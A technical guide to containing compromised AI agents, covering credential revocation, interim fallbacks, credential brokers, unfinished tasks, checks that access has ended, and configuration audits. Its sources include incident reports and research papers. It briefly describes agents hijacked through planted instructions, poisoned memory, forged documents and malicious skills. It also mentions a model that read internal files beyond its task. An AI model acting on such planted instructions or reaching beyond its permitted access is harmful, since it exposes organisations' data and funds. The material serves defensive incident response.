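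In the Medicare portal case, the agent belonged to another organisation and got in without a credential, so Services Australia had no agent credential to revoke and took the portal offline instead. But OpenAI reported by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, which often contain keys. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. If the agency's own logs had expired, it could not have checked this, and the safe course would have been to replace every key in those files.

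## What will take over the agent's work

Before a team cuts off an agent, it should know who or what will do the agent's work in the meantime. Saul reports that many AWS customers improvise containment during an incident. They kill an agent and corrupt the systems that relied on its output, roll back a model and break the services built on it, or isolate a vector store (a database that AI systems search for relevant documents) and take down production. In his account, containment then does more damage than the attacker because nobody had worked out which business functions depended on each component.

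He presented this at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, although his slides give the year as 2025. The slides contain no cases or figures, and customers who call in an emergency team have probably had worse incidents than most. So his account is good evidence that containment can cost more than the attack, but not that it usually does.

### The decision tree

Saul wants responders, machine-learning engineers and business owners to agree on a decision tree for each AI component before anything goes wrong. The tree covers what the component does for the business, the containment options (revoke, roll back, isolate, disable or fall back), what the business would lose under each option, and who has the authority to accept that loss.

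Suppose the invoice agent sends forty payment reminders each morning and pays a dozen approved supplier bills each afternoon. Its tree might look like this:

| Option | What happens to the work | Cost of one day | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the email tool | Payments continue, reminders stop | Some customers pay a day late | The responder on duty |
| Disable the payment tool | Reminders continue, bills wait | Late fees on bills due that day | The finance manager |
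| Roll back to last month's configuration | Both continue on older settings | Staff check everything the agent produces | The agent's owner |
| Revoke the credential | Both stop, along with anything else that uses the credential | Both costs above, plus the other programs' work | The finance director |
| Fall back to manual work | Both continue, slowly | Most of a day for one person | The finance manager |

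Saul ties approval to thresholds of business impact as well as technical severity. This lets a junior responder stop the reminders at three in the morning without waking anyone. Stopping payments on the last day of the month is much worse than stopping them on the third, so the tree should mention such dates.

The four questions cover the harm containment could do, but not the harm of leaving the agent alone. Saul's closing slide includes the consequences of doing nothing, and a team should add those as a separate row, with the name of whoever decides to wait. Otherwise the tree makes waiting look harmless, and someone can leave a stolen credential working without signing for that decision.

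### Choosing an interim fallback

Manual work is usually the quickest fallback to arrange because staff already have their own logins. For example, one person can send forty reminders in two hours, at three minutes each. Staff can't do all the work of an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day, but often only a few of those tasks are urgent. They can pay the bills due today, for instance, and leave the rest.

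A simple script can also take over routine jobs, such as emailing a fixed template to every customer more than thirty days overdue. No model reads incoming text, so instructions hidden in an email can't redirect the script. It needs its own credential, and a person has to handle the customers who don't fit the template. Writing the script in advance helps, because few people write good code during an incident.

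In read-only mode, the agent keeps running without the tools that change things. It drafts the forty emails and a person sends them. This fits the advice in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) to remove the narrowest risky capability, and it suits an agent that went outside its task. It is a poor choice for a hijacked agent, which would keep reading confidential records under an attacker's influence. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents working on infrastructure should have separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. A team that has separated them can switch the agent to read-only mode at once by revoking its permission to apply changes.

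Switching to another company's model seldom helps, because a second agent that reads the same mailbox with the same credential has the same problem. It is also less dependable protection against outages than it seems. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. The article recommends having a second path that somebody has tested. That advice applies to every fallback here, including the manual one, because staff forget how to do a job that software has done for a year.

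### Replacing the credential in stages

If nobody outside has the old credential, the team can keep it working while it sets up the new one:

1. Create a new identity, not just a new key for the old account. The service's log will then separate old calls from new ones, and the new identity won't inherit permissions that nobody remembers granting.
2. Give it only the permissions that the agent's legitimate tasks have used. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets, which needs to read the queue but to write only routing and labels.
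3. Make one harmless call with the new credential from the place where it will run.
4. Move the programs on the dependency list across one at a time, with the most urgent first. After each move, check that the program's calls appear in the service's log under the new identifier.
5. Watch the old credential until nothing uses it, then revoke it.

The second step is a form of containment. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at the May workshop that containment for agents has to limit what they are authorised to do, rather than isolate segments of the network.

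The fourth and fifth steps are easy to get wrong, even for a company that changes credentials regularly. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine replacement of the key that Cloudflare's R2 storage service uses to reach its own disks. Engineers created the new key at 19:49 UTC and installed it half an hour later, but they left one parameter out of the command, so the key went to a development copy of the service instead of the live one. At 20:37 they deleted the old key, which the live service was still using.

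Nothing happened for an hour because the deletion took time to spread. From 21:38, all writes and about 35% of reads failed. Engineers tried deploying another new key at 22:30 and left out the same parameter. Service returned at 22:45, after 67 minutes.

No attacker or AI agent was involved, and the engineers followed the right sequence. But they saw no errors and wrongly concluded that the live service had changed keys. Cloudflare now requires staff to find the new credential's identifier in the storage system's own logs before they delete the old one, and two people have to check the change. Errors took about an hour to appear, and incident teams could face a similar delay, so a dependent service that still works ten minutes after a deletion may fail later.

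Waiting for calls under the old credential to stop can also reveal an intruder. Once every known program has moved to a new credential, any call that still arrives under the old identifier comes from a forgotten program or from a person who shouldn't have the credential. A forgotten program is worth a short delay but an intruder isn't, so the team should revoke the old credential if it can't quickly tell which is making the calls.

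### When old and new must not overlap

Running two credentials side by side is safe only if the intruder can't get the second. In late February 2026, for example, attackers took a privileged token from the automated build system of Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, replacing them took a few days, and the attacker could have used a still-valid token during that time to steal the new secrets.

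On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one of its GitHub components to code that steals credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes this to old credentials that still worked after they were replaced. Aqua removed the malicious files within about three hours, but on 22 March the attacker returned, published more malicious images and made internal repositories public. Revoking every exposed credential at the same moment would have cut off the attacker's access, whether they had stolen new secrets or kept old ones.

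Trivy also had an outage, even though it replaced its credentials in stages. BoostSecurity found that one of the project's scheduled jobs failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then recovered after about 36 hours. This is consistent with someone changing a token without updating the programs that used it. The team seems to have interrupted its own work without removing the attacker's access.

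Overlap is unsafe in the following situations.

| What the intruder has | Why overlap fails | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the secrets store | The intruder can read the new credential as soon as someone saves it | Cut off whatever identity can read the store, create new secrets in a different store, and revoke all the old ones together |
| A refresh token | It keeps producing new access tokens, whatever the team does to the current one | Withdraw the whole grant, then have the user consent again |
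| Control of the agent or its host | The new credential goes to the place the old one leaked from | Run the replacement on a fresh host, and connect it to the old agent's memory and mailbox only after a clean rebuild |

In all of these cases the team revokes first and accepts the gap. While the hold is on, it can shorten the gap by listing the credentials to revoke, having a person ready at each service, deciding the order in which dependents come back, and arranging the manual work that will cover them. An administrator working from a clean machine can sometimes generate the new credentials in advance and keep them out of every shared system until the old ones stop working. The team should still try to make all the revocations within a few minutes of each other.

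If an outsider has used the credential and the team doesn't know whether one of these situations applies, the team should assume that one does. An intruder who can call one service has usually tried the others.

### Brokers that hold the credential for the agent

Replacing the agent is much easier if it never had the credential. A credential broker, or gateway, is the kind of proxy already mentioned, which attaches the credential when the agent makes a call. It can also check first whether the agent is allowed to make that call. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that checks each tool call against a profile.

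*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps keys away from a fleet of agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in shell settings, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent runs in one container, and a second container beside it holds the keys, adds the key to each request and returns the answer. Someone who hijacks the agent can send requests through the second container, within its limits on destinations, rate and size, but can't copy the keys.

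With a broker, the team can replace a credential in one place without reconfiguring the agents. It can also cut off one agent by removing that agent's permission at the broker, while the others keep using the same underlying key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) extends the idea to agents that hand work to other agents. At each handover, its broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the last and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. Revoking a token also revokes those derived from it.

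A broker can stop issuing new tokens, but OpenAI warns that earlier ones stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. All 16 of their security checks passed. For example, the agent's code could make an authenticated call to GitHub even though they did not find the credential in any of the places they checked, and no credential reached three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. But one of the two connections did not work, because the broker put the key in the request's header and the service, an economic database, expected it in the web address. A team that changes a credential at the broker should therefore send a test call through it before relying on it.

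Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats, each out of 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the pattern makes sense because the broker hides a credential without reducing its permissions. They didn't measure how long it takes to replace a credential, so the speed advantage is a reasonable inference from the design.

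In the design described in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), every change an agent makes must pass through the broker, so a broker outage blocks all of those changes. Large installations run many copies of the broker, and a copy that uses a stored list may keep accepting a permission for a while after someone revokes it. The interim fallback should therefore work without the broker.

An attacker who gets into the broker gets everything it holds. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies use to reach AI models, and it stores their keys for each model provider. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let any user of a gateway redirect the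 gateway's requests to their own server and collect the provider keys. SecurityWeek reports that attacks on another flaw began 36 hours after a public database listed it, and that the attackers immediately targeted the tables of stored credentials.

LiteLLM's maker has had the same problem with its own tools. In May 2026 it accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs its AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to reach the tool and take a token that controlled all the company's code repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces three stolen GitHub tokens to that key. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole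 its users' credentials, and people downloaded it about 49,000 times.

A company whose broker may be compromised should rule out any overlap. Before any compromise, it can limit the potential damage by giving each agent its own identity at the broker, with few permissions and a fixed list of destinations, as Thakker advises in Help Net Security's interview.

### Half-finished tasks

An agent is often in the middle of a task when the team stops it. OpenAI points out that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so the team has to stop that work separately and then find out what the agent had started.

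The hardest case is a request that got no reply. If the agent asked the bank to pay a bill and the connection dropped, the bank may or may not have made the payment. Trying again could pay the bill twice. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, a design for controlling what agents may change, treat such an outcome as unknown and forbid automatic retries until the service itself has confirmed what happened. Their rules suggest sorting the agent's tasks like this:

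| State of the task | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | The host's history contains no call | Let the fallback do it |
| Refused | The service rejected the credential | Check whether earlier steps went through, then let the fallback do the rest |
| Completed | The service's own records show the result | Mark it as done |
| Accepted but waiting | The service lists it as pending | Let it finish, or cancel it at the service |
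| Unknown | The agent sent the call and got no answer | Look it up at the service, and don't retry yet |

Suppose the invoice agent was paying twelve supplier bills when the team paused it. The bank confirms seven payments, the host's history contains no payment call for another four, and the call for the last one timed out. A member of staff pays the four and searches the bank's records for the last one by invoice number. If it isn't there, they wait until the bank has finished processing that day's payments and check again before paying, because the delayed request can still arrive.

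Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same one. Whoever takes over should reuse the agent's original reference when retrying a payment, because the service will treat a request with a new reference as a new payment. Similarly, if the agent was copying database records when it stopped, the replacement should overwrite by record number instead of adding rows, so that a record copied twice appears only once.

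He and Yu build a similar safeguard into the gateway. Each approved action comes with a permission that works only once, and a lost reply doesn't restore it. In their tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly one success per permission, and a retry after a lost reply sent nothing more to the target. They ran everything on one workstation against a mock service and didn't test recovery from a crash. The gateway treats two permissions issued separately for the same bill as two payments, so during a handover someone has to cancel the old agent's unused permissions before the replacement gets its own.

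The team should trace each unfinished task to the request behind it and delete those that came from planted instructions, or the replacement will finish the attacker's work. The team can't recall a request that a service has already accepted, so undoing it takes a new action, such as a refund or a corrected record. He and Yu require separate approval for that action and evidence that the original change took effect. Without that evidence, a company may refund a charge that never went through.

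## Revoking the credential and checking that access has ended

Once a replacement is ready, or the team has decided to do without one, someone revokes the credential. The issuing service usually confirms within seconds that it has recorded the revocation, but the agent, or a thief with a copy of its credential, may still be able to act for minutes or hours.

### Why a revoked agent can keep acting

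*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created it. Revocation changes the original permission, but the copies keep working until a service checks them against it, and some services never do.

Suppose an administrator revokes the invoice agent's grant at 10:00. Four things may outlast it.

| What survives | Example | What ends it |
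|---|---|---|
| Access token | The accounting system accepts a token from 9:50 until 10:50, because it checks only the signature and expiry time | Expiry, or a block at the accounting system |
| Cached authorisation | A tool gateway looked up the agent's permissions at 9:58 and reuses the answer for fifteen minutes | The next lookup, or clearing the gateway's cache |
| Token passed to another agent | A sub-agent holds a narrower token of its own | Revoking that token too, unless the issuer cancels derived tokens automatically |
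| Queued job | The mail service checked the credential when it accepted forty emails for noon, and won't check again | Cancelling the emails at the mail service |

Tokens that agents pass on are the hardest to find. Some designs let an agent narrow its own token and give it to a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no record of the narrowed token. Parakhin notes that the OpenID Foundation calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved". Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may keep a cached result after losing access to its source.

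### How much can happen before a token expires

Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, calculates the most that an agent can do after revocation. Let *v* be the agent's speed in calls per second, and *T* the number of seconds the credential has left when the issuer revokes it. If no service checks with the issuer, the number of unauthorised calls, *D*, satisfies:

*D* ≤ *v* × *T*

At 10:00 the invoice agent's access token had 50 minutes (3,000 seconds) left, so at two calls a second the agent could make 6,000 more calls. Parakhin uses the token's full lifetime for *T*, which is the worst case, when revocation comes just after the issuer creates the token.

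His alternative is a credential that is good for a fixed number of uses, *n*. After *n* calls the agent has to ask the issuer for a fresh one, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. If the agent had already made *k* calls by then, it has *n* − *k* left, so:

*D* ≤ *n* − *k* ≤ *n*

The limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed, because a faster agent only uses up its budget sooner. Parakhin compares this method with two others. If the issuer notifies every holder and the notice takes *d* seconds to arrive, the limit is *v* × *d*. If the agent's credential is checked with the issuer every *c* seconds, the limit is *v* × (*d* + *c*).

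He simulated all four methods in three settings, measuring time in abstract steps called ticks. The figures below show the average number of unauthorised calls across ten runs.

| Setting | Notify holders | Periodic check | Expiry only | Budget of *n* uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales agent making 100 calls per tick, revoked at the start | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 (60-tick lifetime) | 50 (*n* = 50) |
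| A chain of payment agents, revoked at tick 100 | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 (120-tick lifetime) | 32.3 (*n* = 60) |
| An agent that speeds up to 12 calls per tick, revoked automatically | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 (3,000-tick lifetime) | 16.0 (*n* = 100) |

The 120-fold improvement in the first row follows from the chosen numbers, since 100 × 60 is 6,000, which is 120 times the budget of 50. Nothing in that run was random, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real services behave. The simulation in the third row ended at tick 300, long before any of the 3,000-tick credentials would have expired, so its expiry-only figure is too low.

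For the payment agents, the budget did slightly worse than expiry because the agents were slow and their credentials had only 20 ticks left at revocation. At one call an hour, an agent would take about two days to use up a budget of 50 calls. A credential should therefore have both an expiry time and a call budget, which gives *D* ≤ min(*v* × *T*, *n*).

The budget applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions and a budget of 50 for each could still make 500 calls. As Parakhin acknowledges, it also limits the number of actions but not their harm, and a hijacked agent might use its last call to delete a database. Smaller budgets require more requests to the issuer. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10. Something other than the agent also has to count the calls, or a thief could ignore the limit.

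Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold credentials limited only by time, which is advice for designers. A responder usually faces an ordinary token with an expiry time, and can use *v* × *T* to decide whether to let it expire or block the agent at each service. If that comes to 6,000 calls to an accounting system, a block is worth the trouble.

### What counts as finished

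Two papers from autumn 2026 define when revocation is complete. Under both definitions, the issuer's confirmation is not enough, but the papers cover different problems that can occur after it.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, follow the revocation on its way to the gateways that enforce it. They divide the journey into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
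|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The recipient has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The recipient has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on the list has blocked the credential and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action took effect through any of those gateways during a set observation period |

Revocation is complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 show progress, but Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based on them alone can be reliable. For example, two cases can have identical records up to C3, but every gateway then blocks the credential in the first, while in the second the notice never reaches one gateway, which lets a call through. Someone who sees only those records has to give the same answer in both cases, and "complete" would be wrong in the second.

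In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trace everything that came from a grant, including delegated credentials, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations. They consider the grant finished, a state they call quiescence, only when three conditions hold. Every service that could carry out an action under the grant must have installed a block, called a fence. Every action that a service accepted before its fence went up must be accounted for. All work passed from one service to another must have a known outcome.

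The last condition is there because two services can each look idle while a message is travelling between them. For example, the mail service might report an empty outgoing queue just before the accounting system sends it a reminder, and the accounting system might report nothing pending just after. The reminder would still go out even though both reports were accurate.

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on a grant: finished, not finished, and indeterminate. If a service can't show whether it has blocked the old grant, the verdict is indeterminate, and waiting doesn't change it to finished. This is stricter than most incident reports, which tend to record access as revoked as soon as nobody sees further activity. A finished verdict doesn't mean that the agent has stopped, since it may have other grants, or that anyone has reversed what it did.

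Most companies can't obtain the full certificate that Zhu and Wang propose, because it needs cooperation from every service involved. A team can still use the definition by listing the services that the grant reached and marking each as blocked, not blocked or unknown.

### Signals between organisations

In the Salesloft incident, hundreds of companies had no shared way to learn that the tokens they were accepting were stolen. Several standards address parts of this problem. OAuth token revocation lets a program ask an issuer to invalidate a particular token. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard notes that a revocation may reach some servers later than others. Global Token Revocation distinguishes accepting a request from completing it and allows an optional notice on completion. Completion there concerns the issuer's own tokens and making the user log in again, and doesn't cover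 whether gateways elsewhere have stopped accepting calls.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) are meant for notifying other organisations of security events, such as a revoked session. The sender can push each signed event to the recipient, which acknowledges it, or the recipient can poll at intervals for waiting events. Both organisations have to set up the connection before an incident, and the recipient still has to act on the events it receives.

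Liu and colleagues tested that last step. They used Keycloak, an open-source identity server whose support for these signals is experimental, to send revocations to two receivers on Amazon's cloud. Each receiver was meant to pass them on to four tool gateways. In the fault condition, a firewall rule cut off the second receiver from its gateways, while everything else kept working. The second receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the sender's records showed success. Its four gateways kept accepting the old permission, and 112 of 225 test calls went through and changed a file or a database row. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways blocked every call.

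The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate installations. The figure of 112 comes from the set-up, which gave the cut-off receiver half the gateways and 112 of the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen. The experiment does show that access can remain fully open after a revocation has been acknowledged and stored.

The researchers then gave a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. When it didn't reach them, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed something. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 task runs, including those in which it kept its access, so a more capable agent might have behaved differently.

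Poll delivery also worked. The gateways behind a polling receiver stayed open until the receiver requested events, then blocked all 225 calls. But a recipient can't use polling to recover an event it has already acknowledged by push, because the sender treats it as delivered. A team that relies on these signals should therefore ask the other organisation whether its services have begun refusing the credential, rather than whether it received the notice.

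### The order of cuts

A responder with several consoles to work through needs an order. One that follows how credentials produce one another looks like this:

1. **Refresh tokens and grants.** These can produce new access tokens, so anything the team cuts before them may come back.
2. **Access tokens.** Revoke them if the issuer allows it. If services accept them until they expire, block the agent at each service.
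3. **Sessions.** A login that a service keeps open, such as a browser session, may no longer depend on the token that started it.
4. **Static keys.** Revoke each one at the service that issued it.
5. **Delegated agents.** Revoke the credentials of sub-agents and cancel the work they have queued.

The start of this order has some experimental support. Zhu and Wang's protocol first stops the issuer from creating new authority under the old grant, then blocks the old authority at each service, and then accounts for queued and delegated work. They tested it in 17 cases on a local system with a simulated service. In two cases they only cancelled the task. The task acknowledged the cancellation, but an action it had already scheduled still went through. The scheduled action also went through in a case where they stopped new authority but didn't block the old authority. In the two cases where they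 did both, the service refused the action. It still refused after a restart and when an out-of-date process tried.

All 17 cases came out as predicted, but none involved a real provider, and they were too few and too controlled to show how often the protocol would fail in practice. They do show that revoking the refresh token, which stops new access tokens from being issued, is only the first step. The responder must also block access at each service.

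The tests don't compare sessions with static keys, but the list should change so that a stolen static key is revoked first. Such a key works without a refresh token, and if it never expires, *T* in Parakhin's formula has no limit. GitHub's incident guide likewise describes revoking exposed credentials as the most immediate action available.

The second change is to put agents and accounts that can create credentials for others, such as the orchestrator behind summary-3, at the top of the list with the refresh tokens. Google Cloud's guidance on threats to AI resources lists four permissions that let one account generate tokens or sign as another, and advises removing them from projects where nobody needs them.

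Revoking a sub-agent that serves several people can stop legitimate work. Zhou and Zhang's VERA method removes one delegation but leaves a shared agent running if another valid delegation supports it. Zhu and Wang add that if Alice's grant ends and Bob's remains, the agent may finish Alice's task under Bob's authority only if his grant independently covers it and the system records the switch. Otherwise the agent could carry out Alice's cancelled task with Bob's permission. Few companies can record that switch today, so pausing Alice's tasks on the shared agent is the practical substitute.

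Three people with a list of consoles can make most of these cuts at the same time. The order matters most when one person is doing everything or a service is slow to respond.

### Disabling before deleting

In guidance it describes as informal, Google Cloud tells administrators to disable a compromised service account and the service account keys in the affected project. It suggests using Activity Analyzer to see when each account and key last called a Google service. Administrators should then delete the account only if they are confident that doing so is safe.

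Disabling a key stops anyone from using it to obtain new tokens, but a thief may already have some. Disabling the account is meant to block those tokens too. Disabling every key in a project can interrupt programs unrelated to the agent, so the list of dependents still matters. Activity Analyzer can help build that list, but it covers only calls to Google's own services.

A disabled account keeps its name and permissions, so an administrator can restore it if the alarm was false. Deleting the account loses evidence. Administrators usually delete it to stop someone from re-enabling it later, and deletion can wait until the investigation is over.

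Agent identities on Google Cloud are an exception. According to the guidance, an administrator removes one by deleting the Agent Runtime instance it belongs to, which hosts the agent. The same guidance's advice on data theft includes a less destructive step for an agent under investigation. The administrator removes the identity's roles until the investigation ends and adds restrictive access policies to the affected resources. This leaves the instance in place for investigators. The policies also resemble the fences that Zhu and Wang recommend, because they sit on the resources.

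### Keys that only somebody else can cancel

OpenCode could not cancel the keys it lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains that OpenCode's hosted Console stored each team's provider keys so that members could share access without seeing them. During the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire, where some of those keys were exposed.

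OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning. Some had already found out from their bills, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). Removing a key from Console didn't protect them because the key still worked at the provider, according to Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées*.

Providers could act as well as account holders, although Lebanon24's summary gives the impression that only account holders could. According to Infobae, Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore users' access and refunded the credits spent during the attack. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* adds that OpenCode still told affected users to revoke and replace their keys with the providers. A provider can detect a stolen key from unusual usage,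 but not if the thief hasn't used it yet.

The same thing happened on a larger scale that month. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, lost AI keys that its customers had stored there, and estimated the unauthorised usage at $740,000, according to The Hacker News (2026).

GitHub lets anyone who has the full text of a token cancel it through a public interface, for five types of token. An intermediary that leaked such tokens could cancel them all itself, without waiting for its customers to read their email. Octopus, which makes software deployment tools, used to email the owner when a key appeared in public code. Prior announced in *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026* that Octopus would cancel the key first and then send the email, accepting that this would disrupt users. Canceling first makes sense for a key that anyone can read, because a thief may find it before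 the owner opens the message.

For everyone else, it is quickest to ask the issuer and the account holder at the same time. The intermediary should send each provider a list of key identifiers, not the keys themselves, and tell customers which keys to replace. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Safeguard advises customers to include keys that other administrators added. Safeguard also warns against assuming a key is safe because its usage looks normal.

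GitHub advises revoking credentials during containment and generating new ones after a full investigation, while Safeguard tells OpenCode users to generate new keys before revoking the old ones. Creating the new key first was low-risk in the OpenCode case because it takes a minute or two and the intruder had no access to the providers' dashboards. Installing the new key everywhere can take hours, and the intruder can keep spending while the old one still works. A customer in this position should create the new key, revoke the old one, and then update the remaining programs, unless an interruption would cost more than the intruder's charges. A low spending limit at the provider can reduce those charges while the customer decides.

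### Checking that access has ended

The October 2026 guidance from three US agencies recommends confirming containment before agents resume. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but an ordinary company can apply this principle with three checks.

To check that access has ended, someone makes a harmless call with the old credential, such as a request for the account's own name, and expects an authentication error. They should test everything the team revoked, including the refresh token, any access token issued before the revocation, and each static key. Safeguard recommends the same test for the OpenCode keys. A call can also fail for other reasons, for example a blocked network or a misspelt address, so the tester should make the same call from the same place with a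 working credential. If that call fails too, the test doesn't show whether the old credential still works.

A single refused call is weak evidence that access has ended when a service has many gateways. Suppose one gateway in eight has missed the revocation and the service sends each call to a random gateway. The chance that ten test calls all reach the other seven is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, and it takes about 35 refused calls to bring that below 1%. If the service always sends the same caller to the same gateway, repeating the call from one machine won't help. Testing each gateway at its own address is better where the operator allows it. Either way, the team should repeat the test after any cached permission would have expired.

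The team searches for the old credential's identifier in the logs of the issuer and every service that accepted the credential. The results need some interpretation.

| What the log contains | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A successful call after revocation | A service or gateway hasn't applied it | Block the agent there and find out what the call did |
| Refused calls from a known machine | A forgotten program | Give it a new credential |
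| Refused calls from an unknown address | A thief is still trying | Look for other credentials the thief may hold |
| Nothing, not even the team's own test call | The log doesn't record refusals, or doesn't cover that service | Use another record |

The team should keep monitoring for at least the lifetime of the longest-lived token, and longer if a scheduled job may still use the old credential. With an automatic alert on the identifier, nobody has to look every day. For services where a wrong action would do serious harm, the team should also check the data itself. Liu and colleagues counted the files and database rows that appeared during their tests instead of relying on the gateways' replies, since a gateway that hasn't applied a revocation may also report wrongly.

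Revoking a token usually leaves in place whatever the intruder or agent created with it, so responders also need to look for those things. GitHub's guide lists several kinds to check for in software repositories, and Google Cloud's guide adds some for cloud accounts.

| Left behind | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| New app or OAuth authorisation | It has tokens of its own |
| Webhook to an unfamiliar address | The service sends data there after each event, without any login |
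| Deploy key | It gives direct access to a repository |
| New or altered runner (a machine that executes automated jobs) | It can see the code and secrets that those jobs use |
| Workflow file | It runs the intruder's code the next time something triggers it |
| Unfamiliar service account, agent identity or session | It is a separate way to log in |
| Malicious package or program file | It runs wherever somebody installs it |

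The most efficient way to search is to list everything the compromised identity created or changed since its earliest suspicious use, then do the same for any account on that list. GitHub's guide tells responders to return to containment whenever they find something new, which here means revoking those accounts too. The search should come after revocation, because an intruder with a working token can add a webhook during the search. If an access token stayed valid until 10:50, the team should search again after that time.

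For jobs that are already under way, GitHub's guide includes cancelling workflow runs and, if necessary, switching off automated workflows for the whole organisation.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation only affects future requests. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read fifty records still has them in its context after it loses access to the database. It can repeat them in its next answer or pass them to a sub-agent that never had permission to read them. Once investigators have copied what they need, the team should end the agent's sessions and clear the records from its memory and from any other agent that received them.

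The remedy for anything that has left the organisation depends on what it was. Changing a stolen password makes the thief's copy useless. A publisher can withdraw a malicious package, but it stays on every machine that has already installed it until someone removes it. Money is sometimes recoverable, as it was for OpenAI's customers after the OpenCode breach. If a list of customers' home addresses is stolen, the company can only tell the customers that someone else has it.

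## Auditing the configuration before an agent runs again

Revoking the agent's credential and clearing up what it left in other systems don't change the agent. If the team issues a new credential and restarts the agent with the same prompts, memory, tools and permissions, the cause of the incident may still be there, and the agent will have working access again.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes malware that used the settings of coding agents to restart itself. In May 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It also added a command to the agents' settings that ran at the start of every session. The command restarted the program that stole credentials and looked for other repositories to infect. A developer who replaced every stolen key and then reopened the coding agent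 would have exposed the new keys too.

Revoking the old credential does not remove every cause of a compromise, and the cause need not be malware. Suppose the invoice agent paid a supplier's bill into a thief's account. It may have stored a false memory that the supplier had changed banks, or found a forged letter in the document index it searches. Someone may have installed a bad skill (a package of instructions and code for a particular kind of task) or planted a line in a tool's description. Or the agent may have had permission to edit bank details, which it never needed. All of these problems would remain after the credential was replaced.

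### The snapshot and the audit

Before revoking the credential, the team should take a snapshot of the agent's configuration as it was during the incident. The audit compares that snapshot with what the agent was supposed to be running. The audit can take days, so it comes after revocation.

Some parts of the configuration aren't on the agent's machine. Revocation can lock the team out of the memory store and the document index, as it can with the agent's traces, and the tool descriptions on a supplier's server may change by the next day. A team that is short of time can copy these first and copy the files on the agent's disk after revocation, which doesn't remove them. It should keep the files as well as their hashes, because a hash shows that a file has changed but not how.

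Matsuoka recommends a different order, in which responders revoke credentials and cut network access before they preserve logs and record hashes. He is writing about many agents destroying data at once, a case in which nobody should wait for a copy. If a hold has already stopped a single agent, a delay of a few minutes does little harm.

The only configuration question that must be answered before revocation is whether other live agents run the same faulty configuration. Cutting off one agent does not stop another that loads the same skill or reads the same memory store, and which may already be following the same planted instruction.

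If the team knows which item is at fault, it can search the other agents' hosts for that item's hash. Otherwise, it should list every agent that shares a prompt, skill, memory store, document index or tool server with the compromised one, and pause those that can send or delete anything or make payments. The new federal key practices also include pausing similar agents, according to the National Law Review.

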